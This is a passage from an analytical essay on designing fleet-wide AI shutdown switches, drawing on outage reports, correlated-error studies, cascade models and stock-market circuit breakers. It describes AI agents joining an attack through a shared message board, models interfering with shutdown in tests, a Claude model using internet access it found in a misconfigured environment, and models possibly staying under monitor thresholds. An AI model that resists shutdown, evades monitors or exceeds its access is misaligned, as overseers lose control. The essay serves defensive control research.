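An AI shutdown would be easier to reverse than the CrowdStrike outage in one respect, since customers' computers would still work and the developer could restore the model centrally. But customers would have unfinished tasks to check, and they might not know when the model would return or whether it would behave as before. The CrowdStrike case is evidence that stopping and restoring can take very different amounts of time, but it is a weaker guide to how long either would take. A contract that sets a deadline for stopping a model should also cover how customers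 will resume work.

Physical equipment can add further delay. *The Law of Stop* describes a hypothetical agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants to run its own computations. Switching off the agent doesn't restart the plants, and their capacity takes several days to return. Israel lost most of its desalination capacity in early September 2026, though the cause was a bacterial bloom in the sea.

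### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose that stopping a fleet costs C, that the feared harm would cost L, and that the harm has a probability p of happening. A stop would avert a share r of the harm. If nobody stops the fleet, the expected loss is p × L. If somebody does, the loss is C for certain, plus the expected harm that the stop fails to avert, p × (1 − r) × L. Stopping is the cheaper choice when:

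p > C / (r × L)

The table uses invented figures, with a harm of $100 billion in every case.

| Situation | Cost of stopping (C) | Share of harm averted (r) | Stop if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few essential services depend on the model | $2 billion | 1 | 2% |
| The stop averts only half the harm | $2 billion | 0.5 | 4% |
| Dependence has raised the cost tenfold | $20 billion | 1 | 20% |
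| Both problems together | $20 billion | 0.5 | 40% |

A 10 percent chance of the catastrophe would justify a stop in the first two cases but not in the others. Dependence can therefore leave a switch unused even though it works and nobody has been negligent. Dependence also builds up without anyone choosing it. Each hospital or bank that adopts the model makes a future stop slightly more damaging for everybody, but has no reason to consider that damage when it signs the contract.

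The threshold for the developer may differ from society's, because the developer bears only part of each cost. If it would lose $1 billion by stopping but pay for only $5 billion of the harm, it would wait until the probability of harm passed 20 percent. This may explain why Vermeer doubts that a company would use its switch unless it was liable for failing to act.

Nobody will know these numbers precisely in an emergency, and waiting for better evidence lets harm accumulate, which lowers r and raises the threshold. The formula is more useful before an emergency, for checking whether a stop has become too expensive to order. It treats every loss as money, but many people would accept a lower threshold if the harm were mass death.

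People may also fail to stop when stopping would cause little disruption. *The Law of Stop* cites aviation research finding that pilots abandoned only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to abort and try again. Most of the continued landings presumably ended well, and a developer that had seen many false alarms might become similarly relaxed about stopping.

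Past AI incidents are weaker evidence of such reluctance. *The Law of Stop* used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. Where the system was an agent or the harm was physical, and a stop should have been possible, the main thing missing was the technical means to stop the system. People refusing to use a working switch is so far mainly a future problem.

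### Making a stop cheaper

SB 1047 would have required developers to weigh the disruption to infrastructure, but reducing that disruption takes fallbacks, such as an older model, simpler software or trained staff. If a fallback could avoid four-fifths of a $20 billion loss, C would fall to $4 billion and the threshold from 20 percent to 4 percent.

Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security told ITPro that organisations should first identify which critical processes contain AI models, which suppliers those processes rely on, and which data and systems connect to them. They can then arrange fallbacks for the most important processes. He expects smaller companies to be more exposed, because they are likely to depend on the same frontier models and have less money for alternatives.

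A fallback also needs spare capacity. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reported faults within about 80 minutes, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Some observers suspected that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, although OpenAI blamed a routing error. The coding tool Cursor was disrupted even though it uses several suppliers, and it blamed the problems at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*.

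If a supplier with half of all traffic stopped and its customers moved to the remaining suppliers, those suppliers would have to carry twice their usual load. An older model from the same developer would be an easier fallback to supply because it could run on the computers that the stopped model had been using, but it may share the fault.

Partial stops, such as slowing a model or exempting some customers, also reduce C, the cost of a stop. Suppose that exempting hospitals and power companies cuts the cost from $20 billion to $5 billion but lowers the share of harm averted from 100 percent to 80 percent. The partial stop is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 6.25 percent. The full stop is better only above 75 percent, when averting the remaining 20 percent of the harm justifies the extra $15 billion.

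The developer would need the list of exempt customers before the emergency. In June, officials took two weeks to produce the list that let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected institutions. Exemptions are also riskier than these figures suggest, because a faulty agent may do the most damage in the places where losing it would be most harmful. It would be safer to stop those customers last, giving hospitals and power companies a short, fixed time to reach a safe state and put their own people in charge, while everyone else loses the model at once.

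## Whether a shutdown still works when many instances fail at once

The case for a fleet-wide shutdown depends on many instances failing together, which is more likely the more strongly their failures are correlated.

### What a small correlation does

If 10,000 instances each have a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, an average of 10 fail per day. If they fail independently, the standard deviation (how far the daily number usually strays from the average) is about 3, and more than 20 fail on the same day less than once a year.

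Now suppose that any two instances have a correlation of 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means that they always fail together. Once one instance has failed, the chance that another fails on the same day rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. For N instances with failure chance p and correlation ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

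Without correlation, the expression in square brackets equals 1. Here it is about 101, so the standard deviation grows tenfold, to about 32. The average is still 10, so correlation adds no failures in the long run, but it concentrates them in fewer days.

The correlation alone doesn't determine how bad those days are. In one fleet with these figures, nothing fails on ten days out of eleven, and about 110 instances fail on the other. In another, about 10 instances fail on an ordinary day, but on one day in 100,000 all 10,000 fail. Both fleets average 10 failures a day with a standard deviation of about 32.

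The first operator would discover the shared fault within weeks, but the second could watch its fleet for decades, measure no correlation and reasonably conclude that its instances fail independently. Fleet-wide shutdown is meant mainly for the second fleet, whose operator can learn very little about shared faults from a record with no correlated failures.

### How often models make the same mistakes

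Copies of a model do not behave identically, because the software picks each word partly at random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates this randomness from the errors that copies share. It tested 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. It subtracted each model's average error on each question and found almost no correlation between two copies' remaining errors (between −0.01 and 0.03). The copies' answers varied randomly around the same wrong answer, so asking more copies averages out the random variation but does not reduce the shared error.

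This makes a group of copies much less useful than its size suggests. By a common measure, n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A simulated market of ten such agents got 67.6 percent of its forecasts right, no better than the 70.2 percent of one agent working alone. The ten agents were all right or all wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

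Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had more options, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. In a third, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

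Models from the same company shared more errors, but the difference was only about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known link between them, gave the same answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions both got wrong.

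Those models are old, but later tests found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. The best single model scored 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (the paper's figure is 1.3).

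Researchers disagree about whether models from the same family are more likely to share errors. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among models with the same underlying design, but the 15 small models in the Fermi test were not distinguishably more alike within families than across them. Fifteen models may be too few to show a modest difference. Either way, a customer can't safely assume that models will fail independently because they come from different suppliers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes the same point and recommends measuring how similarly the models behave, then checking whether that predicts joint failures.

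Mixing models still has some value. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI to write, defend and test the same software, cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as expected if the models had failed independently, and the result depended heavily on which models the researchers combined.

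All of this evidence concerns wrong answers rather than the harmful actions a fleet emergency would involve. Some of the agreement between models may come from the questions themselves. If one wrong option is especially tempting, people might choose it too, so agreement above chance doesn't prove that two models share an internal flaw. Faulty answer keys can also produce apparent agreement, though in the Fermi test removing the suspect questions changed the average shared error by only about 5 percent. The studies still make it unreasonable to assume that instances, or rival companies' models, will fail independently, but they don't estimate how often a whole fleet would do something dangerous.

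### One fault, one switch

When many agents fail because of the same fault in the weights or in a recent update, engineers can stop or correct them all with one change instead of diagnosing each one separately. In 2025, for example, OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version.

A simultaneous failure is also easier to detect. Suppose customers have a 1 percent chance of noticing and reporting each faulty instance within an hour. With 10 faulty instances, the developer has about a 10 percent chance of receiving any report in that hour. With 1,000, at least one report is practically certain, and the developer will probably receive about ten describing the same symptom.

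But the developer may have no time to use these advantages. When a fault spreads gradually, staff can watch 10 failures become 20 and then 40, and debate the next step while most of the fleet is still healthy. In a synchronised failure, most of the harm may occur at the same time as the first clear sign, and any delay in deciding what to do affects the whole fleet.

Staff could also have too many alarms to examine. Twenty people who each need ten minutes per alarm can clear 60 in half an hour, so if 10,000 instances trigger alarms together, 9,940 will still be waiting. OpenAI has a sensible rule for its research systems, under which activity that nobody has cleared within 30 minutes is supposed to stop. That rule doesn't cover the customers' fleet, where pausing everything would be much more expensive. Grouping the alarms into one incident would save most of the work, but somebody has to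 recognise the pattern first. If the company agrees on triggers in advance, staff could have less to decide at that point.

A company can run as many AI monitors as it likes to address the staffing problem, but correlated errors limit the benefit of adding more. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows this mathematically. If monitors built on the same model have a correlation r in their errors on some kind of danger, averaging their readings can't reduce the error variance below a fraction r of a single monitor's. With r at 0.5, two monitors cut the variance by a quarter compared with one, ten cut it by 45 percent, and no number of them can cut it by more than half.

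Even monitors that differ from the model they watch can share its mistakes. Kim and colleagues used AI models to grade other models' answers and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model marks the wrong answer correct. Graders also underrated models more accurate than themselves, which for a monitor would mean more false alarms. People would be slower monitors, but their errors are more likely to differ from the model's. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the human forecasters were substantially more accurate than the best model, so they were a better check than another model would have been.

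The fallback may fail for the same reason as the monitor, especially if it is an older model from the same developer. If the cause is a malicious document that misleads several companies' models, a customer's second supplier may have stopped its models too. Each developer would then have to order its own stop at about the same time, with its own evidence, staff and resellers.

A country whose services all rely on one model is more exposed to a single fault, but one company can shut that model down. Using five models makes it less likely that all the services fail together, but stopping a failure that affects all five requires five working shutdown mechanisms. Using several models is still better for essential services, provided that their operators have tested whether the models fail on the same tasks.

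### Granovetter's crowd

Instances can fail together because they share a defect, even if they have no contact with each other. Failures can also spread when instances react to what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed how suddenly behavior can spread this way.

He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins, and two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are rioting.

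If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by another person whose threshold is 2, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1.

The general rule is that the share of people rioting at the next step equals the share whose thresholds the present riot has already met:

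r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people with a threshold of x or less. The riot stops growing when the two sides are equal. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer individuals' dispositions from what a group does. A reporter might call the first crowd radicals and the second solid citizens, though the crowds differ by only one member in 100. This implies that testing the average instance in a fleet may reveal almost nothing about whether a cascade will start.

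His model assumes that people respond to their thresholds without error. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) made the response probabilistic, so that a person might join slightly too early or drop out again. A small amount of this randomness made crowds more predictable, because an occasional early joiner kept the cascade going past a gap such as the missing threshold of 1. Randomness could also start a cascade in a group with no instigator, and these effects grew with the size of the group.

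AI instances probably resemble the second version more closely, since their outputs vary at random. If one session in a million starts a harmful action that others might copy, a fleet handling a million sessions a day has about a 63 percent chance of at least one such start on any day. An operator of a fleet that large shouldn't rely on there being no instigator.

### Hidden preferences and surprise

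*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used a related model to explain why revolutions surprise even those with the most to lose. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive.

Kuran's explanation is that people hide what they want. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of pretending. While the opposition looks weak, many people who dislike the government support it in public. If some event makes the opposition look slightly larger, those with the strongest dislike change sides first. This makes the opposition larger still and safer for the next group to join, so public support can look solid until shortly before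 it collapses.

Afterwards the collapse looks inevitable, because people no longer hide their complaints and historians can collect them. Kuran argues that historians therefore overestimate what anyone could have known beforehand. People who review AI incidents risk making the same mistake. A warning message can look unmistakable in a report about a disaster, though it may have been one of thousands that week, nearly all of them harmless.

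### When the comparison with AI holds

A cascade in Granovetter's sense requires instances to observe one another. Separate chat sessions usually can't, but agents that share files, inboxes or a message board can. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the Hugging Face attack shared a message board, which is consistent with a cascade. But the agents were working on similar tests, so they might have settled on the same shortcut independently, with the message board only making it easier.

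The agents' behaviour must also depend on how many others are taking part. It might do so because an agent treats others' actions as evidence that something is allowed, or because a plan only works with enough participants. The process can advance step by step only if the agents' thresholds differ. Copies with the same weights and similar instructions might all have nearly the same threshold. Nothing would then happen until the number of participants reached it, and then almost all of them would join, with even less warning than in Granovetter's riot.

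Kuran's explanation also requires a model to behave differently when it expects people to notice. The model needn't have feelings about its government or its developer, since training could produce the same pattern by penalising some behaviour only when monitors catch it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have more commonly begun to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This is evidence that good behaviour in a test can mislead, though it doesn't show that fleets are concealing a common plan.

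Unlike the CIA in Iran, researchers can also run the same model thousands of times, change one detail of the situation each time, and examine its internal activity. They might still miss a disposition that appears only when many other agents are active, unless they also test large groups.

Copies can fail at the same moment without observing one another if they all react to the same public event, date or widely shared document. In a cascade, where copies react to one another, cutting the connections between them or stopping the first few might be enough, just as changing one person stopped the riot in Granovetter's example. If every copy is reacting to the same event, those measures achieve little and only stopping the whole fleet will work. Staff who can't tell which is happening would do well to cut the connections at once and prepare the full stop while they investigate.

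Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, although *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) doubts that the results are strong evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear. Operators therefore shouldn't design a stop that needs the model's cooperation.

### Two switches with a shared weakness

A developer can guard against a failed shutdown switch by adding a second switch that also stops the whole fleet. If each switch fails on 1 percent of attempts and the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 attempts.

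But the two may share a weakness. Engineers often estimate the effect of such common-cause failures with the beta-factor method, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes. It divides each component's failures into a shared fraction, β, which disables all the components together, and an independent remainder. The probability that both switches fail is then approximately:

β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

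If a tenth of failures are shared, the chance that both switches fail is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about once in 925 attempts. That is about eleven times the figure for independent failures. More than nine-tenths of the risk comes from shared failures, so the improvements most worth funding are those that reduce them.

| Arrangement | Chance that every switch fails |
|---|---|
| Two switches, no shared failures | 0.00010 |
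| Two switches, a tenth of failures shared | 0.00108 |
| A third switch with the same shared weakness | 0.00100 |
| Two switches, with only a twentieth of failures shared | 0.00059 |
| Two switches, each failing half as often, a tenth shared | 0.00052 |

If all failures were independent, a third switch would make the system a hundred times safer. If a tenth of the failures are shared, a third switch removes only about 7 percent of the risk. Removing half of the shared failures cuts the risk nearly in half without adding anything new.

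The value of β is hard to find. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to software in the digital control systems of industrial plants in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. They emphasise identifying what couples supposedly redundant programs, because a shared cause can disable them together only if something connects it to each. Two AI stop channels might be coupled by a shared login system, network or configuration software, or by reliance on one engineer who knows the procedure. If both channels run the same faulty code, β could be close to 1.

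An average failure rate can also mislead, because operators would use the switch in a fleet-wide emergency. A channel that fails 1 percent of the time in normal conditions may fail far more often when its network is overloaded or an intruder has changed its permissions. The companies' own accounts of three large outages show where links between an emergency and a channel's failure had gone unnoticed.

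### Facebook in October 2021

On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command meant to assess the capacity of Facebook's global network instead disconnected the company's data centres from one another. According to Facebook (2021), an audit tool meant to block dangerous commands failed to stop this one because of a bug. The company's domain name servers could no longer reach the data centres. They were programmed to treat this as a sign that they were faulty, so they withdrew the routes by which the rest of the internet could find them.

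Engineers then could not reach the equipment remotely, because the normal network and the out-of-band channel, a separate backup route, were both down. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages had also stopped working because they needed the domain name system. The company sent people to the data centres, where physical security slowed their entry to the buildings and their access to the machines. The outage lasted more than six hours, according to Bisnow.

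In the formula's terms, Facebook had two channels and a shared cause disabled both. Facebook didn't explain in its report why the out-of-band route failed, and it told Communications of the ACM that it had nothing to add about the audit tool. Other companies therefore can't check their own systems for the same fault, but they can check whether their emergency route depends on the same names, passwords or cables as the normal one.

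Restarting the services carried its own risk. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged anything from electrical systems to caches. Facebook brought the services back in stages. It had practised losing whole regions, but never the entire network.

### Google Cloud in June 2025

Google Cloud's failure of 12 June 2025 is a better test of an off-switch, because Google had built one in advance. On 29 May it had released new code to the service that checks whether customers' requests are allowed. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part didn't run during the release because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. The code included what Google called a "red button" to turn that part off.

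At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the system and reached every region within seconds, and the permission service crashed everywhere. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The red button was ready at about 25 minutes, and engineers finished applying it everywhere within 40. These times come from *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice in which Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report.

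These engineers worked quickly and had a switch built for the purpose, but they still needed about half an hour after finding the cause. A developer whose stop procedure depends on writing or distributing a change during the emergency should expect delivery to take longer than the 35 seconds that OpenAI advertises for its research jobs.

Google's recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one of its largest regions. As the crashed programs restarted, they all requested data at once and overloaded their database. Programmers normally prevent this by making each program wait a random, increasing time before each retry, but Google hadn't done so. A million agents resuming together after a pause could overload a model's servers in the same way.

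Google's status page was also down, so Google didn't post its first report until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. In an AI shutdown, a customer in that position might not know whether its agents had stopped or were still running unmonitored.

### Cloudflare in December 2025

On 5 December 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of the world's web traffic, began when staff used a "killswitch", a mechanism for disabling faulty rules. They were strengthening protection against a newly disclosed software flaw and wanted to turn off an internal testing tool that was in the way. They followed the standard procedure and had used the killswitch successfully several times before.

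But nobody had ever applied it to a rule of this type. The software correctly skipped the rule but then looked for the rule's results, which didn't exist. This error, unnoticed for years, made servers return error messages instead of websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), the change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within about a minute. It affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of the company's web traffic. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, and they had restored all traffic by 09:12.

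Cloudflare had used the killswitch successfully before, but only on other kinds of rule. An AI developer might similarly practise by suspending one customer or retiring an old model, then discover during an emergency that the same command behaves differently when applied to a whole fleet. Cloudflare's newer software, written in a programming language that catches this kind of mistake, handled the change without error. A developer can therefore benefit from having two independently written versions of a stop mechanism, even if both do the same job.

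Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) connects this outage with a longer one on 18 November. In both, a wrong setting reached the entire network within seconds. The company's own security systems then kept staff from the tools they needed, some of which depended on services that were down. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had failed. By May 2026, Cloudflare had given staff backup ways to access 18 important services.

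OpenAI had the same trouble on 11 December 2024, when it installed a new monitoring service that overwhelmed the control plane of its servers. The service had passed its trial the day before. Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 p.m., the same minute that customers began to notice, but OpenAI (2024) reported that the repair was "very slow because of the locked out effect".

### A switch that is fast and fails in the right direction

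These outages are strong evidence that a fault can disable a system and the means of controlling it together. They are a poor guide to how long an AI shutdown would take, because none involved a model doing harm and nobody had to decide whether stopping was worth the disruption. Staff also agreed on what they wanted and met no resistance.

The companies' remedies don't all suit a shutdown. Cloudflare now sends most internal configuration changes to a small part of its network first and reverses them automatically if errors rise. A stop order has to move faster than that, and automatic reversal could be dangerous because a successful stop causes a sudden rise in failed requests, which could trigger the reversal. A very short trial might be acceptable. In the earlier example of a million-agent fleet, trying the command on 1 percent of the agents for two minutes would let the rest do about 33,000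 more agent-hours of work, less than 4 percent of what the fleet did in the day after the order. A developer facing an active attack would probably skip the trial.

A more serious conflict comes from Google's main remedy, a promise to make its permission service "fail open", meaning that requests go through if a check breaks down. Cloudflare prefers its systems to keep using the last settings that worked and, in some cases where there are none, to fail open. This is sensible for a website, because customers would rather have a page with one check missing than no page.

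OpenAI's Control Room stops research jobs through a permission check. If a check like that broke down during an emergency and was set to fail open, the instances it was supposed to stop would keep running. The same would happen if instances followed the last answer they received, because that answer was permission to run. The check would have to fail closed, so that an instance stops when it gets no answer. But then every breakdown of the permission service would cut off every customer. If the service were unavailable for 0.01 percent of the year, customers would lose all access for about 53 minutes, and a company competing on reliability would be tempted to stop the check from failing closed.

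Short leases are a workable compromise. Each server could run for ten minutes on its last permission, then stop unless it received a new one. Customers would not notice most brief faults in the permission service. If the control systems failed along with the fleet, servers that still enforced the lease would stop about ten minutes later, even if no engineer could log in to shut them down.

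## Automatic triggers, drills and independent checks

A lease stops servers without anyone giving an order, and a company can settle most other parts of a shutdown in advance too. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for preparing emergency protocols before people lose control of an AI system. A company also has to test whether its protocol works, because Cloudflare caused an outage by following the standard procedure for its killswitch.

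### What has to be ready beforehand

The developer needs a list of what is running. Listing agents by group is more practical than listing them individually, because they start and stop too quickly to track by hand. Each entry would give the model version, the operator, the outside systems the agents can change, and the command or telephone number for stopping them. If nobody can fill in that last item, a stop order will miss the group.

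The shutdown order should travel over an out-of-band channel with its own accounts, network connection and stored addresses. Ideally the channel can only stop instances, so an intruder who took it over could cause an outage but couldn't start anything.

At least two named people should be on duty at all times, and either should be able to order a stop alone, though restarting can require both. They need to know that the company won't punish them for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary, or they will wait until they are certain that a stop is needed.

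A company can set thresholds beforehand, with higher ones triggering wider stops. For example, it might block a tool automatically when monitors flag the same unauthorised use of it in 0.1 percent of sessions within ten minutes, and stop a whole region at 1 percent. If a fault shows up in only one kind of work, the company can stop just that task, such as running code, while the model still answers questions. Stopping one region suits a bad update that has reached only that region, but does little about a fault in weights that every region uses.

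An automatic fleet-wide stop needs a very low false-alarm rate. A program that checks the fleet every minute and wrongly orders a stop once in a million checks will shut down a healthy fleet about once every two years. It makes more sense to automate the less disruptive measures and give a person a fixed time to cancel a fleet-wide stop before it takes effect.

The rules for restarting should state what must be true before the model comes back. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity testing after an outside tester's misconfigured environment left a Claude model with internet access, which the model found and used. It resumed testing with conditions of this kind in place: checks that test environments were isolated, monitoring for attempts to leave them, and a way to end a test before an unauthorised action took place, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity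 Testing After Claude Incidents*.

### How stock markets stop themselves

American stock exchanges have had automatic halts, called circuit breakers, since 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in a day. Under the present rule, trading in all US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent, trading ends for the day. The two shorter halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., to protect the normal close. The US markets regulator, the SEC, made the rule permanent in its order *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

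Regulators and exchanges needed several attempts to reach these numbers. The 1988 rule set its thresholds in Dow points instead of percentages. A fall of 250 points was 12 percent in 1988 but only 4.5 percent by 1996, because share prices had risen. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, and on 27 October 1997 the market hit both. Most people in the industry thought that falls of 4.5 and 7.2 percent had not justified halts, so the next version used 10, 20 and 30 percent. Those thresholds proved too high in May 2010, when the market dropped about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt.

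An AI company could easily repeat the mistake of 1988 by using a fixed number as its threshold. If it chooses 500 alarms an hour for a fleet of 100,000 agents and the fleet grows to a million, the threshold will be reached when the problem is only one-tenth as common. A threshold set as a share of sessions is reached at the same alarm rate whatever the size of the fleet.

The present thresholds have been in force since 2012 but were not reached until the pandemic, when the market fell 7 percent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. On 16 March, it did so one second after the opening. Each time, staff at the exchanges opened a conference call before the halt and kept it open until trading resumed. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and several large trading firms, found that trading in all of the more than 9,000 listed securities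 stopped on time.

About 5,000 options trades still reached the reporting system after the halts, and the exchanges cancelled them. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where futures on the index trade, did not receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard the announcement on the call, about a minute late, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. A reseller that relies on a telephone call from an AI developer would face the same kind of delay. Whatever its AI systems did during that delay would often be harder to undo than a trade, which an exchange can cancel under its own rules.

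The SEC concluded that the halts worked as designed and apparently did no harm, but that the evidence was inconclusive on whether they calmed the market. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little or no earlier trading for comparison, and prices usually settle after the opening anyway. A drill can likewise show that a stop works without showing that it helps.

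### Do people rush to act before a halt?

China introduced its own circuit breaker in January 2016. A fall of 5 percent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent closed the market for the day. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities dropped it.

The usual explanation is the magnet effect. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese Stock Markets* (2015) describes how traders place aggressive orders as a limit comes near if they fear that they won't be able to sell later, which pushes the price towards it. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC saw some evidence of this in China and recommended raising the first American threshold from 7 to 10 percent.

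Research on the effect is divided. The 2015 paper cites studies that found it in Taiwan and South Korea, and one on US Treasury bond futures that found prices tended to reverse instead. Results for China also conflict. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports a magnet effect, with the volume of sell orders growing as trading dried up. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found the opposite effect before individual shares reached their daily price limits, and it was stronger for falls than for rises.

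Research by WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts. The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect. It argued that the index fell further after each 7 percent halt, to lows between 8 and 12.2 percent, but was not drawn to the next threshold at 13 percent. This argument is rather weak, since 12.2 percent is close to 13, and three of the halts came so soon after the opening that traders had hardly any time to react to the approaching threshold.

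The design of the halt probably matters more than whether there is one. Traders have little reason to panic over a 15-minute break, but good reason to sell at once if they expect the market to close for the day. China put only two percentage points between the short halt and the closure. The American thresholds of 1997 were almost as close together, and according to the Working Group, people believed at the time that this had added to the selling after the first halt. For an AI developer, the lesson could be that the first automatic measure should be brief and disrupt customers little, with a wide gap between its trigger and the trigger for a full stop. Otherwise customers who see a shutdown coming may start as many jobs as they can while the model is still running.

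### Where the comparison fails

The harm done by an AI fleet has no equivalent of the S&P 500, a single public number that updates every second. A developer has to count alarms from its own monitors, and if the monitors share the model's fault, the count may stay low throughout the emergency. Staff can also keep the count below a threshold by reclassifying alarms, which an exchange cannot do with a fall in the index. A capable model that learned the exact thresholds might stay just under them, so a company should say publicly that it has thresholds but keep the detection settings away from the model.

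Halting a market also does less harm than shutting down a fleet of AI systems. Shareholders who can't trade for 15 minutes still own their shares, but when a hospital's referral agents stop, patients are left waiting. A trading pause also gives traders time to reconsider what shares are worth. A pause alone doesn't fix a faulty model, so the restart has to depend on finding the cause.

Competing stock exchanges follow the same halt rule under one regulator. AI developers have no common rule, so if one company's models stopped automatically, its customers' harnesses would switch to other developers' models.

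Developers could still bring systems back in stages, as markets do with trading. Since October 2020, index futures have resumed trading five minutes before shares, so that traders have some recent prices to go by. A developer could restore 1 percent of a fleet, watch it for a fixed period and then restore the rest.

### What to measure in a drill

Timing in a drill should start when the simulated fault begins, so that the result includes the time taken to detect the fault and decide how to respond. Staff shouldn't know in advance which alarm is the test.

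The drill's report should give both the median and the slowest stop time. If nine drills take two minutes each and a tenth takes three hours, the median is two minutes and the average is about 20. A company that publishes only its typical time would leave out the three-hour drill, which is the one that revealed a problem.

Residual activity needs measuring at fixed times after the order, and separately for the developer's service, each reseller and customers' machines.

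To catch false confirmations, the company can place harmless test agents throughout the fleet that each write a line to a separate log every few seconds. If the dashboard shows that everything has stopped but 3 of 200 test agents are still writing, the confirmation was false for 1.5 percent of the sample. The log must not depend on the systems behind the dashboard, or one fault could disable both.

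Recovery time should be measured until customers' work is back to normal, including any tasks the shutdown interrupted. After the trading halts of March 2020 ended, every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes, and all other securities within 30. The fourth reopening was the quickest, which the Working Group attributes partly to the practice firms had gained from the first three.

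Preparing for a drill can uncover faults. In 2019 the exchanges planned their first test of reopening on the morning after a 20 percent fall had halted trading. They discovered that they had intended to reopen in different ways, and that one of the systems distributing prices would have rejected the official closing prices of many shares after such a halt. They corrected both problems in March 2020.

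The exchanges ran that test and a later one on Saturdays, when the markets were closed. AI fleets run every day, so any drill on the whole fleet cuts off customers. A developer could stop one region for two minutes at a quiet hour, with notice, or practise on a copy of the service. Neither would show how the shutdown command works across the whole fleet, so the developer should still schedule a full stop occasionally and tell customers to use it to test their fallbacks.

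### What thirty successful drills prove

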